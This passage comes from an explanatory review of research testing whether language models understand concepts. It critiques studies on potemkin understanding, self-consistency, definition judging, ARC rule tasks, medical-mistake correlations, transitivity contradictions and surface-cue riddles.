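The models were worst at classifying biases but best at generating examples of them, and for game theory it was the other way round. A missing concept should cause trouble in every task, so some of these errors probably have other causes. In one game theory task, the model has to generate a table of nine outcomes in which an exact number are Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. A model could understand Pareto optimality and still get the numbers wrong. In the bias classification task, three psychologists labeled each post by majority vote, so an answer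 marked wrong may sometimes match the judgment of the one who was outvoted. The psychologists also saw a definition of the bias on the screen, while the question the researchers quote for the models only names the concept.

Haikus raise a similar problem because a model handles text as tokens and may count syllables badly. It might then be like McGinn's person with a headache, who has a concept she can't use at the moment. This explanation is weaker for the ABAB poem, since GPT-4o could tell that the two words in its poem didn't rhyme when the researchers asked it directly.

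### Models that grade their own answers

A model that misapplies a concept may have a wrong but consistent interpretation of it, or it may have no single interpretation. To distinguish these cases, the researchers asked nine models for five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a fresh session, they showed each example to the model that had written it and asked whether the example was an instance of the concept. A model that wrongly believed a haiku's middle line has eight syllables would write a haiku that way and later accept it as an instance.

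The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases. Doubling this in the same way gives an *incoherence* score of 0.22. The scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, to 0.64 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 scored 1.04 on game theory, slightly worse than guessing. A model couldn't do well by saying "yes" to everything, because half the examples were supposed to be non-instances.

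This is better evidence of a conflict than the benchmark, because it doesn't rely on anyone's labels. But it doesn't show which answer was wrong, and unless the test is repeated, it can't distinguish a lasting conflict from sampling noise. In 2026, Mancoridis and Hitzig extended this kind of self-checking to ten models, including GPT-5.2.

A second procedure started from questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five more questions on the same concept, answer them, and produce a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then graded the answers in new queries, and the researchers counted every grade that differed from the expected one. They report a potemkin rate of 0.62 and call it a lower bound.

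They argue that if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and both kinds of mistake reveal a misunderstanding. If the model accepts a wrong answer, the procedure misses the mistake, so the true rate can only be higher than the measured rate.

One of the paper's examples shows both the strength and the weakness of this test. Claude had to say how two people are related if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers. It answered "third cousins", which is right because the two share great-great-grandparents, but then marked the answer incorrect. The test caught a real error, but Claude may know what a cousin is and have miscounted the generations when grading.

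"At least 0.62" is too strong a claim. The researchers got this figure by doubling the share of grades that differed from what they expected, which was only about 31%. Doubling makes sense for a choice between "correct" and "incorrect", but the result is no longer a proportion. A model may also write an ambiguous question, in which case its answer and its grade could both be reasonable. The researchers told the grader to accept an answer only if all of its reasoning was completely correct, so a trivial fault could be enough for a rejection. And if the "subtle error" left the answer correct, a grader that accepted it would have judged well, but the procedure would count the grade as a potemkin.

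The argument supports a lower bound of about 31% on the share of grades that involve some mistake by the model, provided the questions were clear. It doesn't give a lower bound on misunderstood concepts. The results for individual models also suggest that the two procedures measure different things. Claude 3.5 had the lowest potemkin rate, 0.36, but one of the highest incoherence scores, while o3-mini had almost no incoherence and a potemkin rate of 0.66.

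### Whether people would do better

A student may memorise the definition of Pareto optimality, recite it perfectly and then misjudge every game in the exam. This is consistent with the formalism, which defines a keystone as something that only people who understand the concept can get right, but it suggests that a definition alone is often not a keystone. If so, a model that defines a concept and then misuses it may have only memorised the definition, as some students do.

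Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a keystone may need more than a definition. In a simulation, they also required up to four correct classifications, then counted a model as understanding the concept if it answered ten further questions correctly. Models met this standard 19% of the time with the definition alone and 40% of the time with four classifications added. The researchers call the gains modest, and the longer exam didn't solve the problem. But the standard is demanding, since even somebody who is right 95% of the time would get ten questions in a row right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Compared with that, a rise from 19% to 40% is substantial.

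Both figures are hard to judge because the researchers didn't give the tasks to people for comparison. They reply that the questions weren't too hard and offer examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. In one, GPT-4o explained that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. When asked for a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it gave a length that wouldn't work, although any length between 5 and 9 would have. The example is convincing, but selected cases can't show how many of the errors are equally strange. The claim that the models' answers are unlike any person's therefore goes further than the evidence. The narrower finding that these models often misused concepts they had just defined correctly doesn't need a human baseline.

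Being able to define a concept isn't necessary for understanding it either. Many people who can tell Dora's lie from her mistake would struggle to define a lie. Peacocke's account of implicit conceptions allows for this. A tester who counted only the concepts a model could define would miss those it uses well but defines badly.

### False definitions of software terms

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested the related ability to judge whether a definition is correct. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary and made a false version of each. They deleted a phrase in 2,678 of them and replaced words with related but wrong ones in the other 1,940. They expected models to accept the genuine definitions, which had probably appeared in the training text, and to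 miss many of the false ones, but they found the opposite.

| Model | Genuine definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 74.6% | 63.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 57.1% |
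| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 56.3% |

A model that rejected everything would average 50%, the same as one that guessed. GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected nearly everything, so it has the best score on false definitions and the worst average. This bias towards "no" is the opposite of the tendency to say "yes" to every story.

The researchers also read 200 explanations from each model. When models rejected genuine definitions, most of them usually cited faults they had made up. In 62% of the sampled cases, GPT-5.2 with reasoning instead made an accurate criticism but demanded more precision than the standard requires. This is a disagreement about how complete a definition should be, and it is weak evidence about whether the model has the concept.

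The printed prompt also raises a serious doubt, because it has the question "Is this technical definition correct?" and a space for the definition but none for the term. If the models never saw the term, they had to guess what each text was supposed to define, and a rejection would often be reasonable. They also saw only one wording of the question.

In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one other model rejected. The standard defines *standby redundancy* as the use of redundant elements that remain inoperative until a failure occurs in a primary element. The false version stops after "a failure occurs". GPT-5.2 accepted it, but in its explanation it restored the missing detail, that the failure occurs in a primary element. Similarly, Opus accepted a definition of *demand paging* (loading data only when a program needs it) that left out where the data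 goes, but wrote in its explanation that the data goes into main memory.

Ejaz and colleagues suggest that wide background knowledge works against these models because they fill a gap in a definition instead of detecting it. This is plausible, but the 78 cases are under 2% of the false definitions. The other models also rejected most of the genuine definitions, so a rejection from one of them is weak evidence that the model had found the missing phrase. Over the whole test, reasoning helped GPT-5.2, doubling the share of genuine definitions it accepted and making almost no difference to how many false ones it caught.

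The shortened definitions are also probably not all false. Readers who know the subject may fill in "of a primary element" without thinking about it. All six set-ups accepted the altered text in 69 cases, 62 of which were deletions. Opus rejected 83.2% of the definitions with wrong words but only 48.4% of those with a missing phrase, as one would expect from a reader who forgives omissions. A model that fills in the missing phrase has given some evidence of knowing the concept, even if it fails to notice the omission.

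### Rules that a model has to work out

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) is the closest follow-up with 2026 models. Instead of the 32 concepts, it uses puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a rule and the solver applies it to a new grid. It adds five tasks for each rule: write a program that carries it out, judge five pairs of grids, make a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work back from an output to a possible input. Each task ran in a new context window with the same demonstrations.

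Five models solved between 63% and 89% of 400 public puzzles in the usual format, but passed all five added tasks on only 21% to 58% of them. Some of this drop comes from requiring a pass on every task, since a model that passed each one 85% of the time, with independent results, would pass all five only 44% of the time. A lot of it also comes from variation between runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were the same in both.

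Beger and colleagues examined this variation with 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every task. Running the five different tasks once each exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% for running a typical single task five times. Without the task of making a new pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. For this model on these puzzles, much of the apparent gap between tasks would also appear when repeating a single task.

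They also looked at cases in which a model had written a program that gave the right result on the puzzle's examples. When the same model got another task wrong, its answer agreed with its own program only 21.1% of the time. They take this as direct evidence of a failure like potemkin understanding. But any wrong answer must disagree with a completely correct program, so the percentage was bound to be low. The result confirms that a model can state a rule correctly and get a related task wrong, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

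The lack of memory between sessions also makes these failures harder to interpret. The weights store something about haikus, but a model has to work out the rule of a new puzzle from the demonstrations each time. It may find the right rule in one session and a different one in the next. A tester could check this by putting the model's own program into the context of the other tasks. If the failures disappeared, that would mean the model could apply the rule but had trouble finding it again.

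Writing the program was the hardest task for all five models on 50 new puzzles, where they succeeded only 6% to 25% of the time. The 2025 models had defined haikus and biases correctly in 94.2% of cases. The comparison is rough because the researchers checked each program against hundreds of grids, so a slightly wrong program would fail, while a slightly vague definition might pass. They also kept a new puzzle if just one of two or three colleagues could solve it, so the puzzles may be hard for people too. Still, training text contains many definitions of a haiku and none of a rule that somebody has just invented, so a correct definition of the new rule is better evidence of understanding.

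## Whether a model agrees with itself across tasks

*Self-agreement* is how often a model's answers about a concept match each other, whether or not they are right. If a model writes a haiku and then says in a new session that the poem isn't a haiku, a tester can see that the two answers conflict without knowing which one is wrong.

High self-agreement is evidence that one rule is guiding the answers, but the rule may be wrong, as with the model that counts every false statement as a lie. Low self-agreement is harder to interpret, because the model may have two rules, or it may have one rule and be bad at writing examples that follow it.

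### Writing something and then judging it

Mancoridis and Hitzig built the largest test of this kind. They took questions from five exams, including general, medical and financial ones, and asked each model to name the concept a question depended on in three words or fewer. The model then produced something with a particular property and, in a separate call, judged whether its output had that property. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, and the results cover 491 concepts and 3,951 pairs of answers.

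The twelve tests fell into three families. In the first, the model edits a multiple-choice question and then answers the edited version. For example, it might change "What is 3 + 5?" to "What is 3 + 15?", leave the options at 8, 9, 10 and 11, and add "None of the above", which it should then choose.

The second family of tasks is about explanations. The model might have to give a correct answer with a bad reason, such as "2 + 2 is 4 because adding them gives five and one has to be carried." It should later recognise that the answer is right and the reason is wrong.

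In the third family of tests, the model produces examples or properties of a concept and then checks them. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the example of the six-yard line in a football stadium and described it as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important. It later answered that the example did not have all of these attributes.

The table gives the average chance-adjusted agreement for the second and third families, where 0 is what guessing would give and 1 is perfect.

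| What the model writes | What it should say later | Adjusted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer with correct reasoning | Both are correct | 0.66 |
| A correct answer with wrong reasoning | Only the answer is correct | 0.58 |
| A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | Both are wrong | 0.79 |
| A correct answer with incomplete reasoning | The reasoning is incomplete | −0.08 |
| An example of the concept | It is an example | 0.89 |
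| An invalid example | It is invalid | 0.67 |
| An example with attributes it has | It has them all | 0.78 |
| An example with some attribute it lacks | It lacks at least one | 0.91 |
| A list of examples | They are all examples | 0.60 |
| A list of properties the concept reliably has | They all fit | 0.77 |

For the two multiple-choice tests, the averages were 0.47 and 0.61 in the part of the study that dealt with medicine.

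Models were good at recognising a single example they had written, but this test is easy in one respect, because a model that chooses its own example can avoid difficult cases. If it only writes stories about obvious lies, for instance, its agreement with itself doesn't show whether it is consistent about misleading remarks. Mancoridis and Hitzig tried to limit this problem by asking for examples other than the standard textbook ones.

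Some low scores may have little to do with the concept being tested. Mistral Large recognised only 28% of its own invalid examples, but the phrase "invalid example" is ambiguous. The instructions include, as an invalid example of maximisation, a company that wrongly claims −x² is largest at x = 5. Somebody could reasonably reply that the company is maximising, but doing it badly.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results show why it helps to read the tests in pairs. It accepted only 39% of its own lists of true attributes, which taken alone looks like a serious inconsistency, but it also correctly found fault with every list that was meant to contain a wrong attribute. A model that rejected every list would score 0% and 100% on the two tests, so Sonnet seems to have judged strictly but could still tell some good lists from bad ones.

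### Whether the disagreements last

To check whether the conflicts were only sampling noise, Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of the pairs five times each and measured how often the result matched the most common result for that pair. The average was 0.923, which is less impressive than it looks because five runs with two possible results can't split more evenly than three to two. The lowest possible value is therefore 0.6, and coin tosses would average about 0.69. On a scale where coin tosses score 0 and perfect repetition scores 1, 0.923 becomes about 0.75.

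Disagreements were nearly as stable as agreements, with average stability of 0.876 and 0.933 respectively. Most of the disagreements would therefore recur in a repeat of the test, and sampling noise can't explain them all.

Self-consistency scores are stable for a given test but can differ greatly between tests. In the 2025 potemkin study, GPT-4o had the worst incoherence score of nine models when it graded its own examples and non-examples. In the study discussed here, it recognised 93% of its own invalid examples and was among the most self-consistent models on several related tests. The two studies used different wording and concepts, and possibly different versions of GPT-4o. One set of prompts is too little evidence to call a model consistent or inconsistent.

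The study also has too little data on each concept to show much about whether a particular model has it. Its 3,951 results are spread over ten models and twelve tests, so each model took each test about 33 times, and most concepts came up only a few times. The study is more useful for comparing models.

### More consistent models and medical mistakes

Companies often have a model check its own work, so they might prefer a model that often agrees with itself. Mancoridis and Hitzig asked whether such models are also more reliable, using 215 doctor-confirmed mistakes that AI systems had made in medical conversations. In one, a patient with heart disease reported chest tightness, and the system focused on anxiety before giving urgent safety advice.

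For each model and each medical concept, such as epilepsy or triage, they calculated the share of these mistakes that the model repeated when it faced a similar patient. They related this share, Y, to the model's accuracy A on exam questions about the concept and its self-agreement C:

log(Y / (1 − Y)) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂C

where Y stands for the expected share. A positive β₂ means that higher self-agreement goes with more repeated mistakes, among models with the same exam accuracy.

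The estimate was 1.116, so a rise of 0.3 in self-agreement multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by e^(1.116 × 0.3), or about 1.4. A model that repeated 50% of the mistakes would then be expected to repeat 58%. Higher exam accuracy went with fewer repeated mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig call the link between self-agreement and repeated mistakes a "consistency dilemma", because companies want consistent models for practical reasons but such models seem to make more of these mistakes.

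The evidence for it is weaker than you would expect from 440 rows of data. The p-value is below 0.000001 when the calculation allows only for similarities between results about the same concept. But results from the same model also resemble one another, and allowing for both kinds of similarity (two-way clustering) raises p to 0.036. Ignoring the similarity within each model is the same mistake as treating 40 answers about one story as 40 independent pieces of evidence.

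The association also disappeared when the researchers compared concepts within each model instead of comparing models with one another. β₂ fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66). So knowing that a model is more consistent about epilepsy than about asthma doesn't help predict which of the two it will make more mistakes about.

One reason may be that the scores for individual concepts are very noisy. The spread of the results implies that each score comes from about one attempt at each of the twelve tests. If those twelve results were unrelated, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.19, close to the observed 0.21. Most of the variation could therefore be due to chance, which would make a real association within models hard to detect. Averaging over dozens of concepts removes much of this noise and makes the comparison between models more sensitive.

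### What a comparison of ten models can support

The main result effectively has only ten data points, or perhaps nine, since one appendix lists ten models but, according to another, Gemini 3 was left out. Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small with so few clusters, so even 0.036 may be too low.

The result depends heavily on one of the twelve tests. Without the test of incomplete reasoning, β₂ falls from 1.116 to 0.617 and its p-value rises to 0.236. Leaving out any one of three other tests also raises the p-value slightly above 0.05.

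The incomplete-reasoning test has a flaw. Its instructions include a sample question that asks which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, with the answer that 11 is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. Mancoridis and Hitzig regard this reasoning as incomplete because it doesn't check divisibility by 5. But the smallest non-prime above 1 that isn't divisible by 2 or 3 is 25, so the reasoning is enough to pick out 11. A model that followed this sample might write a good explanation and then correctly deny that it was incomplete, and the test would count this as an inconsistency.

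That could account for the medical result. A model that has trouble leaving anything out would do badly on this test, but it would probably also tell a patient with chest pain when to call an ambulance. Low self-agreement would then go with fewer medical mistakes, although neither caused the other. This is speculation, but it fits the direction of the association. The researchers' explanation for triage fits less well. They compare medical omissions to a model's failure to detect gaps in its own reasoning, but that failure lowers self-agreement on this test.

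A general tendency to say "yes" could also explain the result, since it would raise most of the scores and might make a model too quick to accept a patient's own explanation of a symptom. The ten models differ in age, size, developer and style, and any of these could affect both figures. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that the comparison is observational and doesn't show what causes the mistakes.

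Despite these objections, we can still draw the more cautious conclusion that self-agreement does not seem to be a good substitute for reliability. If it were, the more consistent models should have repeated noticeably fewer mistakes, and nothing in the data suggests that they did.

### Consistent and wrong

In Mehta's experiment with 200 questions, models were more often right when their repeated runs were consistent. This does not contradict the medical study, because Mehta's experiment compares questions, while the medical study compares models. A model can be more accurate on the questions where its runs agree without being more accurate than a less consistent model.

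Agreement was useful for deciding when to trust an answer. When Mehta counted only the questions on which three runs gave the same answer, accuracy rose from between 74% and 82% to 87% or 88% for three of the four models, but those three left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose by only about one point.

Agreement between runs also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence did. Mehta scored both on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across the three models compared, agreement scored between 0.65 and 0.74, and stated confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.55. A tester who wants to know whether a verdict on Dora is stable should therefore run the question again rather than ask the model how certain it is.

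The result was different for the 36 hard questions, out of 200, that the four models answered correctly less than 40% of the time on average. A model's runs were consistent in 61 cases on these questions, but 52 of those cases were scored as wrong, so the models were apparently repeating the same mistake.

A majority of wrong answers was almost guaranteed, because the questions counted as hard only if these same models had got them wrong. About 30% of the 52 answers marked wrong were also not mistakes. In one case, a model had answered "Pasek and Paul" where the key had "Pasek & Paul". Removing these leaves about 36 real errors out of 61, so a consistent answer to a hard question was still wrong more often than right. With more forgiving scoring, however, consistent runs scored 9 to 16 points higher than inconsistent ones, even on hard questions.

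So agreement does raise the chance that an answer is right, but how much depends on how well the model knows the subject. A rule that works for easy questions may not work for unfamiliar ones. For concepts, the typical cases are the easy ones, so a model that is consistently right about the stolen cake might still be consistently wrong about a true but misleading remark.

### Contradictions about what came first

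Some contradictions appear only when three answers are compared. If a model says that A came before B, B before C, and C before A, any two of the answers are compatible, but all three can't be true. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, looked for loops like this in the answers of twelve models from 2024 and 2025. They asked about every pair in a set, either which of two people or works came earlier or where two American cities or states lay relative to each other.

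To score a model, they found an order that fitted its answers well and counted the answers that went against it. For a set of N items, the score is

inconsistency = answers against the order / (N(N − 1) / 2)

With 20 items there are 190 pairs, so a model that gives 8 answers against the order scores 4.2%. Finding the best order is too slow for large sets, so the researchers used an approximation, and the true figure may be slightly lower.

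No model was free of contradictions on all of the sets. The small ones did badly, with scores of over 50% in many cases, and so did a much larger one, Qwen3-235B. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did much better:

| Set | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent people | 1.1% | 1.1% | 50.1% |
| Works of art and entertainment | 4.2% | 3.7% | 23.2% |
| People from earlier centuries | 13.7% | 9.5% | 56.1% |
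| US cities, east to west | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.9% |

GPT-4o contradicted itself about 13 times as often on a set of earlier people, which includes the Latin lyric poet Hugh Primas, as on a set of recent people, which includes Michael Jackson and Steve Jobs. Both sets use the same concept, *before*, and it is hard to believe that GPT-4o has this concept for recent people but not for earlier ones. More probably, it lacks reliable dates for the earlier people and makes different guesses in different comparisons.

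Lin and colleagues found a similar cause for many of the east-west errors. Longitudes in the United States are negative when measured eastwards, and the models made mistakes comparing numbers such as −82 and −91. These mistakes cause contradictions only if a model makes them inconsistently. A model that swapped east and west in every answer would have a perfect mirror image of the map and a score of 0%. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that never contradicts itself but puts every country at the North Pole, each with an area of one square metre.

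In a second set of tests, the prompt contained all the information needed to work out the answers, so by the paper's own definition the results are error rates, although the table lists them as inconsistency. GPT-4o made no errors about the positions of 20 invented places when it had their coordinates. When it had only the distance from each place to the next, it got more than 72% wrong. It knew how to use "east of", but it couldn't reliably add up a long chain of steps. With the same chain, GPT-o4-mini, which reasons before answering, had an error rate of 0% for east-west and about 3% for north-south.

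If a story used to test the concept of lying requires the model to track who told whom what over several days, the model may give a wrong verdict because it lost track. The tester can write another version that states the relevant facts directly and see whether the verdict improves.

### Making a model consistent

If inconsistency is a fault, removing it might improve a model's answers. An older experiment tested this with judgements about which events are plausible. These judgements should be consistent when the same event is described more or less generally. Suppose a model rates the sentences "Dora ate a cake", "Dora ate a dessert", "Dora ate some food" and "Dora ate an object". The ratings may rise or fall as the descriptions become more general, but it would be odd if the cake and the food were plausible and the dessert was not, since a cake is a dessert and a dessert is food.

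Porada's doctoral thesis, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2025), reports that systems based on language models make inconsistent judgements of this kind. The experiments date from 2021 and used RoBERTa, a much smaller model than today's assistants, so the result is not evidence about current models.

Porada, Suleman and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Event Plausibility with Consistent Conceptual Abstraction*, tried to make a model's ratings more consistent using WordNet, a database that records facts such as that a cake is a kind of food. They compared two versions of the model. The first only received this information, and it matched people's judgements about as well as ordinary RoBERTa did. The second had to choose one level of generality for each event, which removed almost all of the zigzags in its ratings across levels of generality.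 It matched people's judgements better than the first version and RoBERTa on both sets of events.

Here, more consistency went with better answers, but in the medical study it went with more mistakes. This may be because the consistency came from different sources. WordNet is largely correct about which things are kinds of which, so forcing the ratings to respect it added accurate information from outside the model. When a model simply agrees with itself, no such information is added.

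### Whether a model has one map of its concepts

A tester can also check whether a model judges the similarities between concepts consistently from task to task. For example, most people would probably say that a lie is more like a bluff than like a promise. A model with a stable grasp of "lie", "bluff", "joke" and "promise" should show the same similarities whether the tester asks it to rate how alike two words are, asks which of two words is closer to a third, or compares the features it lists for each word.

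Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, used these three methods on 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. The human data came from very different groups. About a thousand Dutch-speaking students in Belgium had listed features of a larger set of things. In the United States, 18 people made 3,600 choices about which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and another ten rated all 435 pairs of words from 1 to 7.

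The researchers used each set of answers to calculate how far apart the 30 concepts were. They then measured the share of the variation in one set of distances that another set could account for, with 1 meaning all of it. The share was 0.96 for features and three-way choices, 0.84 for features and ratings, and 0.72 for three-way choices and ratings. People's answers therefore produced much the same distances despite the differences in method, language and country.

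The researchers also tested language models, including GPT-3 and two versions of FLAN. Within each method, the models' maps were fairly similar to the human ones, but maps from the same model agreed with one another less across methods than the human maps did.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the models. Each human map averages many people's answers, which cancels out individual lapses, and nobody tested whether a single person would produce the same map three times. But this set should have been easy. The human maps mostly separated tools from reptiles, with little detail inside either group, so a system with one stable map should have had no trouble separating them too.

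These models are long out of date, and a newer result seems to show the opposite. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions and asked for the matching word, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Each prompt began with worked examples. Llama 3 70B gave exactly the right word about 80% of the time with one example and about 89% of the time with 24.

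Xu and colleagues mapped how similar the concepts were using the model's internal activations as it processed each description, rather than its answers. They repeated this with different worked examples to see whether the map changed. The map's correlation with the one formed after 120 examples rose from 0.80 after one example to 0.97 after 24. They describe the result as a shared structure that doesn't depend on context.

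Across 67 open models, those whose maps were more like that of Llama 3 70B also did better on a range of language and reasoning tests, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Larger models trained on more text tend both to score higher and to resemble one another, so this doesn't show that the map itself produces the better scores. The similarities between words inside Llama also correlated with human ratings, at 0.78 for one standard list of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word a fixed set of numbers.

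In another experiment, the researchers wrote a prompt that paired a description with a meaningless label instead of the right word, then asked the model for the word that fit the same description. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it gave the right word more often.

Both findings can be true, because the two studies varied different things. Xu and colleagues changed the worked examples but kept the task the same, so "context-independent" means independent of which examples came first. Suresh and colleagues changed the task. Xu's test is closer to measuring agreement within a format, while Suresh's is closer to measuring agreement across formats, and a model can do much better on one than the other.

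The studies also looked at different stages of the process. A model could have one stable internal map and still give inconsistent answers, because each task uses the map differently. Rating a hammer and a saw from 1 to 7 requires the model to turn a similarity into a number, while listing their features requires it to decide which features to mention. The age of the models is another possible explanation, since Llama 3 is much newer than GPT-3 and might do better on all three of the older tasks.

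These two studies alone don't show which explanation is right. A direct test would be to give one current model all three tasks in fresh sessions, then compare the maps built from its answers with each other and with the model's internal map. If the internal map stayed the same while the answers diverged, the model would have a stable structure that some tasks fail to reveal. If the internal map also changed with the task, there would be less reason to think the model uses one set of concepts across tasks.

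The correlation was 0.80 after a single example, and the map became nearly constant only when the context contained about two dozen examples. This matters for tests that use separate sessions, because a fresh session usually begins with a bare question. The arrangement of concepts may then depend more on how the tester asks it.

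## Telling a concept from surface cues

A model's answers can agree across sessions and formats because they all depend on the same *surface cue*, a feature of the wording or format that usually accompanies a concept but doesn't make it apply. Most stories about lying include a false statement, so a model could classify a story as one about lying whenever it contains a false statement, regardless of what the speaker believed. A nervous speaker and the word "denied" are also surface cues for lying.

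### Separating the cue from the concept

Critics who say that language models only match patterns have to name the features that the models' answers depend on, or the criticism can't be tested. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* that if patterns can be as abstract as you like, nearly everything a model does is pattern matching. For example, a statement that the speaker disbelieves and wants the hearer to believe is a pattern, and anyone who spots it reliably can tell lies from mistakes. A model relies on a surface cue if its answers change when the tester changes only the cue, or stay the same when the tester changes only whether the concept applies.

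Suppose a tester writes 20 stories in which somebody tells an ordinary lie and 20 in which somebody gives an honest, true answer. A model that says "lie" whenever a story contains a false sentence gets all 40 right, in every format and every fresh session. More stories of the same two kinds would never reveal that the model is detecting false sentences rather than lies.

Two other kinds of story would separate the concept from its surface cues. In the first, an honest mistake, Dora says the same false sentence but isn't lying. In the second, she lies with a gesture. Sam asks whether Ben ate his cake, and Dora, who ate it herself, nods. This story contains no false sentence, but her nod answers a question and so counts as a statement under the working definition. The last story needed to complete the set is one in which the nod is honest.

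| | Dora lies | Dora doesn't lie |
|---|---|---|
| The story contains a false sentence | She knows she ate Sam's cake and says, "No, I didn't." | She mistook his box for hers and says, "No, I didn't." |
| The story contains no false sentence | Sam asks whether Ben ate it, and she nods, although she ate it. | Sam asks whether Ben ate it, and she nods, because he did. |

Let P₁₁, P₁₀, P₀₁ and P₀₀ be the shares of sessions in which the model says that Dora lied. The first digit is 1 if the story contains a false sentence, and the second is 1 if she lied. Then

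concept effect = ½ [(P₁₁ − P₁₀) + (P₀₁ − P₀₀)]

cue effect = ½ [(P₁₁ − P₀₁) + (P₁₀ − P₀₀)]

A model that always applies the concept correctly has a concept effect of 1 and a cue effect of 0. The model that looks for false sentences has a concept effect of 0 and a cue effect of 1. Real models may fall in between. For example, if the four shares were 98%, 30%, 80% and 2%, the concept effect would be 0.73 and the cue effect 0.23.

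To test whether a model has the concept of lying, the tester can ask it about an honest mistake, where someone says something false but believes it, and a deceptive nod, where someone nods to convey something they know is false. The tester needs both cases because a model can get one right without having the concept. A model that counts every false message as a lie is right about the nod but wrong about the mistake, while one that considers belief but recognises only spoken lies is right about the mistake but wrong about the nod.

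The stories should also differ as little as possible, or the tester may remove one cue and add another. The word "mistook", for example, gives the answer away. A better pair of stories would say that Dora saw Sam's name on the empty box either "before" or "after" she answered him, so that they differ only in the word that determines whether she lied.

### Riddles without a trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) built 30 pairs of questions this way from riddles they found online. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The traditional answer is that his horse's name is Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday comes after Sunday. In another riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, his son and his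 grandson. The altered version has four fish, so there can simply be four people, and the old answer would leave one fish unaccounted for.

The researchers asked nine models every question ten times, each time in a separate API call, which produced 5,400 responses. They asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. They also invited 100 adults to Princeton University, where each person answered three original riddles and three altered ones in writing. Another language model scored the models' answers, and its scores closely matched those of a person who independently scored 240 of the answers.

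| | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | +30.0 |
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% | −34.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | −63.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | −42.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | −17.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | −10.0 |

These scores count alternative answers as correct if they logically solve the problem. Counting only the intended answers lowered people's score on the original riddles to 36.7%, but people's and models' scores still moved in opposite directions between the original and altered riddles. Models looked for a trick in about half of their answers to the altered riddles, compared with 11.6% for people. Looking for a trick accounted for 90.8% of the models' errors on those riddles.

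To test whether the models had memorised the original riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave them the first 40% of each one and asked them to continue it word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A one-standard-deviation rise in the similarity score multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 for the original riddles and by 0.76 for the altered ones.

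Researchers call test material in the training text *contamination*, and they usually worry that it will inflate a score. Here it raised one score and apparently lowered the other, so a high score on well-known riddles is poor evidence that a model works out the answers. Memorising riddles doesn't always lead to the error, though, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many as Claude Opus 4.6 and lost only 10 points.

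One could argue that it is sensible for the models to look for a trick, since text in the form of a riddle nearly always contains one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that a model relying on the form still hasn't checked whether the content calls for a trick. This describes the errors fairly, but none of the nine models could reason at length before answering, so the result concerns quick answers from models released up to early 2026.

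The comparison with people is also less fair than it looks. Each person saw a mixture of original and altered riddles and could notice that some had no trick, while each API call contained only one question. The researchers also discarded eight answers from people who already knew the riddle, though the models had memorized many of the riddles. Someone who has told the cowboy riddle for years might also name the horse without listening to the end, so a fairer comparison would include people who already know the riddles.

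Even by the study's own answer key, five of the 30 originals don't need a trick, such as the one about what is full of holes and still holds water (a sponge). Five pairs out of 30 could contribute at most 17 points to the 34-point gap, so they can't explain the whole result.

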